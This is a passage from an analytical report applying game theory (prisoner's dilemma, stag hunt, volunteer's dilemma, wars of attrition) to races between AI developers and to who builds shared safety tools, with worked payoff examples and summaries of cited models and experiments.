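Legal liability, for example, lowers both *T* and *P*. If *T* falls below *R* while *P* stays above *S*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, which Askell and colleagues consider easier to solve. Repeated dealings can have the same effect, because a company that cuts corners today can expect its rivals to retaliate.

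The fifth factor is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. According to a footnote, games such as snowdrift are an exception because more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate. Trust between developers may therefore make them more careful but less willing to build a shared tool.

This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also point out that companies can agree on a level of care and still compete on everything else.

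### How much risk makes a dilemma?

In later models, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of several possible outcomes. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, studied whether AI researchers would follow voluntary guidelines on safety and ethics. Following a guideline puts a researcher at some disadvantage, but if too few people in a group follow it, everyone in the group risks a loss. In simulations of 100 researchers who tended to copy whoever was doing better, sometimes nobody ended up following the guideline, and occasionally everybody did. In intermediate cases, either a mix of followers and free riders or a state with no followers could last.

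The payoffs in this model can produce three of the games in this report. Suppose two researchers start with 10 each, following the guideline costs 1, and each expects to lose 5 if the guideline fails. If the guideline needs only one follower, the game is a volunteer's dilemma. A lone follower ends up with 9 and the free rider with 10, but both end up with 5 if nobody follows. If the guideline needs both researchers, the game is a stag hunt. They get 9 each by following it together, but a lone follower gets only 4, less than the 5 from ignoring it. In a large group, one person's choice rarely decides the result, so each person usually does better by free riding, as in a prisoner's dilemma. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with small groups and undemanding rules.

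Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled the race itself, building on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first team to finish wins a large prize. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained, but its rivals don't share the loss. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tried a race of this kind on human players.)

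Suppose that reckless teams move twice as fast as careful ones and that the prize is very large. If recklessness carries less than a 50 percent chance of disaster, the teams do better when both are reckless. If the chance is above about 83 percent, they learn to be careful. Between those levels, they end up reckless, although both would gain if both were careful. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance is between 50 and 75 percent. Above 75 percent, each team does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

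All of these cut-offs depend on how much speed a team gives up by taking precautions. The money cost of the precautions doesn't affect them, because the prize is so much larger.

### A table for speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the race to a two-by-two table. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk.

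Suppose arriving first is worth 20 and arriving second is worth 4. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of arriving first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has only a one in four chance. If either accelerates, each loses 2 because of the greater risk of catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 12, 12 | 6, 14 |
| **A accelerates** | 14, 6 | 10, 10 |

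This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of arriving first by 25 percentage points. Arriving first is worth 16 more than arriving second, so accelerating gains the country 4, against a loss of 2.

If the loss from catastrophe is 6 instead of 2, accelerating against a cautious rival no longer pays:

| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
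| **A holds back** | 12, 12 | 2, 10 |
| **A accelerates** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

The game is now a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Both countries would rather hold back, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

In this model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Once one country accelerates, both bear the whole loss, so the other cannot reduce its loss by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which the players race as if the shared risk did not exist.

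Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the loss is 2 when one country accelerates and 8 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 6 by holding back and 4 by accelerating too, so it should hold back. The payoffs now have the same order as in a snowdrift game.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that the usual argument for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects the payoffs it assumes. The paper argues that advocates of racing underestimate its dangers and may overestimate what the winner gains. It adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up because it fears a race may cause one.

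Repeating the game can encourage caution, but it does not in every model. In a second RAND model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The threat of permanent retaliation can keep both cautious if AGI is probably still many rounds away and mutual caution gives them better results in the meantime. In Han and colleagues' model, however, adding teams that copy their rival's last move did not make development safer.

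### When a state would rather pause

Most of these models limit how bad a catastrophe can be for the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, in which a state can lose more than it would gain from a safe victory.

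For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas give two cut-offs. Each state races regardless of what the other does if the harm from the catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, and pauses regardless if it would be more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these cut-offs, the game is a stag hunt. When one state is well ahead, there may also be a range in which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

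Roussel and colleagues therefore reject the common objection that a moratorium must go against a state's self-interest. They also argue that states increasingly see losing control as very harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than the model requires, because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without judging the harm to be several times as large as the prize.

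The argument is harder to apply to companies. A company that cares only about profit can't lose more than it is worth, even if its product kills millions of people. But its managers and employees have more to lose, and Askell and colleagues doubt that AI companies care only about profit.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between zero (a complete pause) and one (racing at full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below full speed.

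There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow as the leader moves further ahead. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

The companies can race forever, or they can "pace" by advancing together along the threshold. When pacing, a leader may stop to let its rival catch up before they continue side by side.

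In one of the paper's examples, a unit of a company's own progress raises its profit by a factor with exponent 2, a unit of its rival's progress lowers it with exponent 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Racing then adds half a unit of capability per unit of time compared with pacing. If both companies race, the extra growth in profit is half of 2 − 1, or 0.5. If the rival will race anyway, keeping up is worth half of 2, or 1. These are the two cut-offs for the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens the companies when they race:

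- **Below 0.5, only racing is stable.** Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they don't face a dilemma. The danger falls on everyone else, whose losses the companies ignore.
- **Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.** Each company would rather pace, but only if the other does too.
- **Above 1, only pacing is stable.** Even against a rival that always races, a company gains by slowing down for a while.

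The middle range resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies that start on the threshold each get 0.40 times their starting profit if both pace and about 0.345 times if both race. If a company with a small lead waits for a rival that never stops racing, it gets 0.340, less than if it had raced from the start. Neither company can therefore bring about the better outcome of both pacing by slowing down alone.

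Secrecy can bring back something close to a prisoner's dilemma. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible, although both companies would still prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Knowing a rival's progress therefore helps here, whereas it was harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they see.

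Faster safety progress favours pacing because companies gain less by running ahead of the safety threshold. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, and the threshold's speed rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cut-offs fall to 0.4 and 0.8 and racing is no longer stable. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

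### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan models the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose that speed. Only the results under the common rule are findings of the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent.

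Gan measures the pressure to race by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points reflect ordinary impatience, and 0.5 points arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the better chance of winning the commercial prize by not waiting.

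One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the common rule's speed, its rivals only reduce the share of their computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race in this model either, because it doesn't limit speed.

If the three labs publish all their capability findings immediately, they slow to the coordinated pace without any rule, because no lab can get ahead and because sharing changes how each lab weighs the hazard. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard. When all three build on the same findings, one lab's research has a third of the effect that all three speeding up would have, on both the arrival time and the hazard, so the benefit and the hazard are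 back in proportion.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. Publishing months late gives a lab a head start, and labs can keep part of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Even the ideal case gives no reason to expect the same from safety tools, because labs that share only their safety work can still race on capability.

### What does a free safety tool change?

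In Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold rises by itself, and in Gan's model labs spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety, so we can't tell from either model whether a developer would pay for a tool that others could use. Developers could face a volunteer's dilemma over producing a tool and a prisoner's dilemma over using it.

A free tool saves its users the cost of inventing it, but using it may still slow them down. In Han and colleagues' model of a race with a very large prize, making precautions cheaper doesn't change whether teams take them. In the same model, careful teams can share selectively, giving up some of their own speed to help other careful teams move faster, for example by exchanging knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, such sharing makes development both safer and faster.

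Even a tool that everyone adopts can lead to more racing. Suppose the two countries in the stag hunt table are both holding back because accelerating carries a penalty of 6. A free tool then makes accelerated development safer and reduces the penalty to 2, which turns the game into the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Both countries accelerate, and each gets 10 instead of 12. If they had already been racing, the same tool would have raised their payoffs from 6 to 10.

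Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest a similar difference between kinds of safety work. Research that raises the threshold faster favours pacing because it lets companies advance further without risk, while research that only reduces the danger of being above the threshold favours racing.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, the labs instead raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. These results depend on the same illustrative calibration.

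The most useful tools in a race may be those that make careful work faster, such as a test that takes an hour instead of a week. In the first RAND table, a country that holds back against an accelerating rival has a 25 percent chance of arriving first. If better tools raised that chance to 45 percent, a country that accelerated against a cautious rival would gain only 0.8 and still lose 2. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, even if the prize and the danger stayed the same.

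## Will anyone volunteer, which developer, and is it enough?

A test that makes careful work faster can calm a race only if some developer builds and publishes it. The two-player volunteer's dilemma has three equilibria. In two of them, exactly one developer provides the test. In the third, each developer provides it with the same fixed probability, so sometimes neither does.

### How often does nobody provide?

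Suppose each of *n* developers provides with probability *p*. A developer that provides gets *b* − *c* whatever the others do. A developer that waits gets *b* if at least one other developer provides, and nothing if all the others wait, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

A developer will leave its choice to chance only if providing and waiting are equally good. Otherwise it would simply pick the better one. In equilibrium, therefore,

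*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. As Diekmann showed in 1985, it follows that:

- each developer provides with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))
- nobody provides with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, *c*/*b* is 0.2:

| Developers | Each provides | Nobody provides | Exactly one provides | Two or more provide |
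|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |

Adding developers makes it more likely that nobody provides the research, even though more of them could. A developer is indifferent between providing it and waiting only if the chance that all the others wait is exactly 20 percent, whatever the group's size. For nobody to provide it, that developer must wait too, and each developer waits more often in a larger group. The chance of failure therefore rises towards 20 percent but never reaches it.

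The mixed equilibrium is also wasteful. Each developer expects a payoff of 8, the same as it would get by building the tool for certain. Five developers therefore expect a total of 40, compared with 48 if one builds the tool and four free ride. About 6.4 of the shortfall comes from cases where nobody builds the tool, and the other 1.6 from duplicated work.

This low payoff has led some theorists to doubt that rational players would randomise. Weesie and Franzen cite the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that players should always volunteer, since that guarantees them the same payoff they would get on average by randomising. But if everyone followed this advice, any one developer would do better by not volunteering, so the outcome wouldn't be stable.

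A higher cost makes it much more likely that nobody provides the tool. Suppose a developer that publishes the tool also loses 3 in competitive advantage, whatever the others do. The total cost is then half the benefit. With five developers, each provides the tool only 16 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises from 13 to 42 percent.

### Are larger groups always worse?

The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion about group size without using this game. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), he argued that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good. *Let George Do It* quotes his claim that larger groups are also less likely to get even a minimal amount.

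The volunteer's dilemma supports that claim only under certain assumptions. One is that a developer that volunteers is sure to succeed, but success in research is rarely certain. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) makes success depend on effort. The players are voters trying to establish a political fact, and a voter who succeeds tells everyone in the same network. When voters have more connections, each one tries less hard but can learn from more people.

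The effect of a larger network depends on how a person's chance of success changes as they keep trying. A larger network leaves people better informed about easy facts, which tend to turn up early or not at all, but worse informed about facts that usually take a lot of effort to establish.

If every extra unit of spending has the same chance of success, group size doesn't change the chance that someone makes a finding. Suppose a finding is worth 10 to each developer, and total spending of *x* leaves a chance of *e*^(−*x*/2) that nobody makes it. Each developer stops spending when another unit would bring it an expected gain of less than 1, which happens once the chance of failure falls to 20 percent, whether there are one, five or ten developers. By analogy, having more developers might make it more likely that one of them catches a simple flaw, but less likely that any of them solves a problem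 that needs years of work.

Ginzburg also notes that experiments usually confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that the whole group fails more often.

### What if the providers share the cost?

In snowdrift, each developer gives up 1 instead of 2 when both provide. Providing therefore yields 9 if the other developer provides and 8 if not. If the other provides with probability *p*, providing yields 8 + *p* on average and waiting yields 10*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 8/9, so each developer provides about 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the volunteer's dilemma. The chance that neither provides falls from 4 percent to 1.2 percent.

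Weesie and Franzen's formula for larger groups gives the following results for the same benefit and cost:

| Developers | Each provides, sharing the cost | Nobody provides, sharing the cost | Nobody provides, each paying in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 69% | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 46% | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 25% | 6% | 17% |

Sharing the cost makes failure less common, but it doesn't remove the effect of group size. In a very large group, the chance that nobody provides the research would still be about 7 percent, even though the cost of joining several other volunteers is tiny. A developer can't count on others to volunteer, and if none do, it pays the whole cost.

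The result can change if working together also lowers the total cost of the job. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, where the cost to each volunteer falls steeply as more join, a larger group may provide the good more often, even though each member is less likely to volunteer. This might apply to a shared set of tests that reuses software and computing facilities, but not to two teams that each have to learn the same things before they can start.

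### Randomising or relying on one provider

Besides the mixed equilibrium, there are equilibria in which one developer always provides and the others never do. For the version with shared costs, Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024) prove in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* that these are the only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If nobody provides, any developer gains by stepping in. If two or more provide, any of them gains by dropping out. A group of five therefore has five such equilibria, one for each possible provider.

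These equilibria avoid both failure and duplication, but they are unfair. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Hebdon and Koh, 2026) adds that it is hard to coordinate on a single volunteer. Identical players who don't know each other can't tell which of them should volunteer. Diekmann explains that a theory of how players choose between equilibria must select the mixed equilibrium if its answer can't depend on how the players are numbered.

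The few frontier developers differ from one another, know who the others are, and can see what the others have published. Anthropic released interpretability software in 2025 and again in 2026, so a competitor planning next year's research has some reason to expect more. For work with an established provider, the equilibrium with one known provider seems the better description.

The mixed equilibrium fits better when the work is new or its early stages are secret. Companies don't set their research budgets at random, but the probabilities can describe rivals' uncertainty about what a company will decide. Two developers that start on the same problem in the same month without knowing about each other are in much the same position as two players who randomise.

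A public draw would combine the advantages of both kinds of equilibrium. Suppose five developers draw lots to decide who builds the tool. Each has a one in five chance of paying 2, so each expects a payoff of 9.6, compared with 8 if they randomise separately and about 9.2 if they randomise and share the cost. Weesie and Franzen point out that players would prefer a draw among everyone to one among only those who volunteer. The loser would also have a reason to accept the result, since building the tool gives it a payoff of 8, which is better than going without, as long as it believes that the others won't step in.

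### Why might the best-placed developer hold back?

Real developers differ in what a tool would cost them to build and in how much they would use it. Suppose a tool is worth 10 to both developer A and developer B. Building it would cost A 1, because A already has the right team, and would cost B 4. The cost-to-benefit ratios are then 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B.

In the mixed equilibrium, A is now less likely than B to build the tool, which is strange because A can build it for a quarter of the price. A is indifferent between building and waiting only if B waits 10 percent of the time, so B must build 90 percent of the time. B is indifferent only if A waits 40 percent of the time, so A builds 60 percent of the time.

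This happens because each developer's probability depends on the other's costs. A's cost of building the tool is so low that A would hesitate only if B were almost certain to build it. If B built it any less often, A would build it every time. B would then stop, and the mixed equilibrium would disappear.

With more developers, the result becomes even less plausible. In one of Diekmann's examples, the good is worth 10 to each of five players, and providing it costs one of them 4 and the others 5. In the mixed equilibrium, each of the four players with the higher cost volunteers about 20 percent of the time, and the player with the lower cost volunteers less than 1 percent of the time. If that player's cost fell below 3.97, there would be no equilibrium in which all five randomised. Diekmann compares this to three people watching someone drown when only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium,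 each of the two who can't swim is more likely to jump in than the one who can.

Olson expected the opposite. His encyclopedia article *collective action* (2008) describes a typical outcome in small groups as the "exploitation of the great by the small". The member with the most to gain provides the good because it benefits even if it does all the work, and the smaller members use the good without contributing. In the example, A builds the tool and gets 9, while B gets 10 because everyone knows that B is badly placed to do the work.

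Diekmann gives two reasons to side with Olson. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate look for an outcome that stands out, and the strongest player providing is an obvious candidate. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten reached the same answer more formally, by comparing how risky the equilibria are. With two players, their test multiplies what each would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. If A provides, A would lose 9 by stopping and B would lose 4 by joining in, for a product of 36. If B provides, B would lose 6 by stopping and A would lose 1 by joining in, for a product of 6. The equilibrium with the higher product is less risky, so A should provide. Most students in Diekmann's two-player experiment also chose in line with this answer rather than the mixed equilibrium.

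The best-placed frontier developer could be the largest company, which may have the most models to check and the most money, or a smaller one, which may have the better interpretability team. If each thinks the other is the obvious provider, these differences no longer help them settle who builds the tool. Diekmann notes that Weesie treated the swimmer example as a question of timing in 1993. Timing matters here too, because a developer that sees nobody building the tool can still decide to build it.

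### Who gives in first?

When developers can wait to see whether another will build a shared tool, each decides how long to hold out, not just whether to build it. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Every developer goes without the tool until one gives in and bears the cost of building it.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, asked who would do a job that nobody wants but somebody has to do. If the game can go on forever, any player might end up volunteering, because any player could be the one who is certain never to give in, which leaves the job to the others.

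A deadline changes this. Suppose the tool will work for ten months, until a new kind of model makes it useless, and is worth 1 a month to both A and B. It still costs A 1 and B 4. We can find the outcome by working backwards:

1. B will not build the tool after month 6, because fewer than four months of use would remain. A will not build it after month 9.
2. Between months 6 and 9, A is the only developer still willing. Since nobody else is going to help, A builds the tool at once if it does not yet exist.
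3. Just before month 6, B would rather go without for a few more days than pay 4. B therefore waits, and A can work this out.
4. The same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, so A builds the tool on the first day.

B never has to threaten anything. It is enough for both to know that B will lose interest first.

The volunteer is usually the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, but a longer horizon can outweigh a lower ratio. If B's models could use the tool until month 14, B would remain willing to build it until month 10, a month longer than A. B would therefore build it on the first day, even though it costs B four times as much. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of professors close to retirement, who are less likely than younger colleagues to volunteer to run a department.

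They also considered players who care how the job is done. This makes no difference as long as each player would still rather have anyone else do the job than do it themselves. But a player who strongly dislikes a colleague's approach may volunteer to stop that colleague from doing the job. A developer that wants its own reporting format to become the industry standard is in this position, and the likely problem is too many drafts rather than too few.

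The argument from the deadline works only if the players know each other's costs, know when the tool will stop being useful, and trust each other to reason back from that end. Developers rarely know when a research method will become obsolete. Even when the end is unknown, Bilodeau and Slivinski consider the same volunteer the most plausible, because the result holds for any deadline, however distant.

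### What does the delay cost?

If no developer is the obvious one to give in, the wait can be long. In lecture notes on wars of attrition, Bulow (2004) says a player is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer when what the player loses by waiting equals the chance that somebody else gives in during that time, multiplied by what the player would gain if that happened.

Suppose five equal developers each lose 1 for every month without the tool, which costs 2 to build and never goes out of date. A developer that waits another month loses 1 but may save 2 if someone else builds the tool. It is therefore indifferent between building and waiting if the others build at a combined rate of one half per month. If all five build at the same rate and this condition holds for each of them, the tool is built after 1.6 months on average. The average would be one month with two developers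 and 1.8 months with ten.

On average, a developer loses 1.6 through the delay and 0.4 from its one-fifth chance of being the volunteer. The total of 2 is what it would have lost by building the tool alone on the first day, so, as in the one-off game, the chance of a free ride leaves it no better off on average.

Even if rapid progress in AI makes each month of delay more harmful, the average loss from waiting stays the same in this model. If each developer loses 2 instead of 1 for every month without the tool, they give in twice as fast, so the average loss is still 1.6.

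The main danger comes from losses that the developers don't bear. Suppose the tool guards against a rare disaster that would mostly harm the public, so each developer loses only 0.1 a month without it. The average wait for someone to build the tool is then 16 months. If developers release new models every four months, they will release four generations in that time, and the public will bear most of the added risk.

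The waiting game also assumes that everyone can see when a developer gives in and starts the work. A safety tool may take months to build, and if the builder works in secret, its rivals may lose patience and start building the same tool. Announcing the project early prevents that, but rivals may then stop worrying about the problem, which is a mistake if the project later fails.

### Does the volunteer do enough?

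A shared tool can exist and still lack improvements that would benefit the group more than they cost. When quality rises gradually with spending, the shortfall can be very large.

Suppose the quality of a tool depends on the amount *q* its builder spends, and the tool is worth 10√*q* to each of five developers. It is a best-shot good, so only the best version counts. A developer working alone chooses *q* to maximize 10√*q* − *q*. An extra unit of spending adds 5/√*q* to the developer's benefit, so the developer stops spending when this gain falls to 1, at *q* = 25.

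Together, the five developers gain 50√*q* − *q*. An extra unit of spending adds 25/√*q* to their combined benefit, so they should keep spending until *q* = 625.

| | Lone provider's choice | Best for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 25 | 625 |
| Benefit to each developer | 50 | 250 |
| Total benefit minus cost | 225 | 625 |

The volunteer spends 4 percent of the amount that would be best for the group, and the group gets 36 percent of the gain it could have had. No free rider has reason to build a better version, because each faces the same choice as the volunteer and would also stop at 25. An observer would see a working tool that every developer uses and might conclude that the problem had been solved.

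The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. If the tool were worth 10 times the natural logarithm of 1 + *q* to each developer, a lone provider would spend 9 and the best amount would be 49, so it would spend about 18 percent of the best amount rather than 4 percent. If extra spending adds nothing once the tool works, there is no shortfall.

A provider that benefits more than the others spends more, as Olson's argument suggests. If one of the five developers gains 20√*q* instead of 10√*q*, it will spend 100 on its own. The best amount for the group also rises, to 900, so this provider spends 11 percent of that amount. Doubling one company's stake in a tool quadruples its spending, whereas adding another free rider doesn't change it.

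The best amount so far is based only on what the developers gain. If the tool were worth another 50√*q* to the public, the best amount in the original example would be 2,500, a hundred times what the lone provider spends. Public money could help close the gap, though some of it might only replace what the provider would have spent anyway.

### What if developers don't know each other's costs?

A developer usually knows its own costs better than its rivals do. It might have an unusually good team, or a half-finished tool it has never mentioned. Because it knows its own cost, it no longer needs to randomise. It can provide the research if that cost is below some cut-off and wait otherwise. Its choice still looks random to its rivals, who can't see the cost.

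Suppose each developer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the benefit is still 10. In equilibrium, a developer whose cost is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, and this gives:

| Developers | Provides if its cost is below | Nobody provides | Expected payoff with a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 6% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 11% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 11% | 8.6 |

Larger groups fail more often here too, yet their members are better off. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) proves in general that when players' costs are private, no member's expected payoff falls as the group grows, although the chance of success may, and members with high costs gain. In a large group, somebody probably has a low cost, so a developer with a high cost rarely needs to act. As the group grows, everyone's payoff approaches that of a player with the lowest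 possible cost, which is 9 in this example.

The chance that nobody provides the tool therefore only partly measures how well a group's members are doing. It may still be the right measure for the public, which loses when there is no tool and doesn't care which developer saved money.

*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that even the chance of success can rise with group size when developers are more uncertain about each other's costs. If costs can be anywhere from 0 to 10, nobody provides the research 25 percent of the time with two developers, 20 percent with five and 14 percent with ten, because an additional developer is quite likely to have costs near zero.

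When developers can wait to see whether another will act, how long each one waits reveals something about its costs. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies a war of attrition between players who value a shared good equally but don't know each other's costs. In the equilibrium it describes, players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost eventually provides the good. Suppose two developers each lose 1 for every month without the tool, and their costs again lie between 1 and 3. A developer with a cost of 1 builds the tool at once, one with a cost of 2 waits about a month, and one with a cost of 2.5 waits about 2.7 months. Waiting leaves the job to the developer with the lower cost, but both go without the tool in the meantime.

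The developers could instead tell each other their costs, but each would be tempted to exaggerate so that another did the work. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, looked for arrangements in which members do best by reporting honestly and then doing as the organisation asks. For projects that need a certain share of members to take part, they found that a simple organisation based on volunteers comes close to the best possible result in large groups. An organisation is most useful when a project would almost certainly fail if everyone decided separately. Incident reporting, which needs many participants, fits this description better than a tool that one developer can build.

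### Does it help to play again?

Developers face a similar choice each time new models need new tools. If two equal developers take turns, each gets 8 in one round and 10 in the next, an average of 9, compared with 8 if they randomise. Turn-taking also needs no punishment to sustain it, because a developer that skips its turn goes without the tool in that round and gets 0 instead of 8. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with two-player games, players mostly took turns when their costs were equal.

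Keeping several developers working together in every round is harder. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a group in which any number of players may volunteer and split the cost. In a single round, the only stable outcome is one volunteer. In a repeated game, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep all the players volunteering if they care enough about the future.

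How patient volunteers must be depends on how many there are. A single volunteer needs no patience, two need the most, and the requirement then falls as more join. It also falls as the group gets larger.

When more volunteers share the same amount of work, a simple punishment can more easily keep each of them from dropping out. Suppose that whenever a volunteer drops out, the others stop too and leave it to do all the work in every later round. If two volunteers each do 1 unit of work, a developer that drops out saves 1 unit immediately but then does 2 units instead of 1 in each later round. It stays if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. If five volunteers each do 0.4 units, dropping out saves only 0.4 units and adds 1.6 units in each later round, so a weight of one fifth is enough.

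Amir and colleagues conclude that it is best for everyone to volunteer, because that is fair, easy to agree on and comparatively stable. This assumes that splitting the work doesn't add to it. If five developers each need their own meetings and legal review to share a job that costs 2, they may do better to take turns.

It also assumes there will be more rounds. A developer that expects to win the race soon, or to go out of business, has less reason to protect its place in an arrangement. In the simple example, a developer that saw only a 40 percent chance of another round would keep working with its partners if it had four, but not if it had only one.

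## How do people behave when they play these games?

In theory, adding developers makes each of them less likely to provide a shared tool, and makes it more likely that nobody does. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people, most of them students, small sums to play the volunteer's dilemma. Individuals do usually volunteer less in larger groups. But larger groups aren't usually more likely to end up with no volunteers, and several experiments found that they were less likely to.

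### Do larger groups fail more often?

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game 20 times in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone in a group earned 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.20 if nobody did. Each volunteer paid 0.20, a quarter of the 0.80 that each person gained from having a volunteer. People volunteered less in larger groups, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. But the share of groups without any volunteer fell as group size increased, whereas the equilibrium predicts that it would rise.

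Goeree and colleagues explain this with "noise". In their model, players usually choose the option that pays more but sometimes choose the other, most often when the two pay nearly the same. This moves everyone's chance of volunteering closer to one half. In a group of twelve, the equilibrium chance is 12 percent, so noise makes each player more likely to volunteer. With that many players, a few extra percentage points each make it much less likely that nobody volunteers.

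A textbook chapter, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, fits the noise model to the same data. The table compares the chapter's estimated volunteer rates with the equilibrium rates and shows the chance of failure under each.

| Group size | Each volunteers (equilibrium) | Nobody does (equilibrium) | Each volunteers (with noise) | Nobody does (with noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
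| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

With two players, noise makes failure more likely, because the equilibrium rate of volunteering is above one half and noise pulls it down toward one half. The estimated chance of failure hardly changes between two players and six, roughly the range that matters for frontier developers.

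Very large groups do even better. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group got €10. Each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

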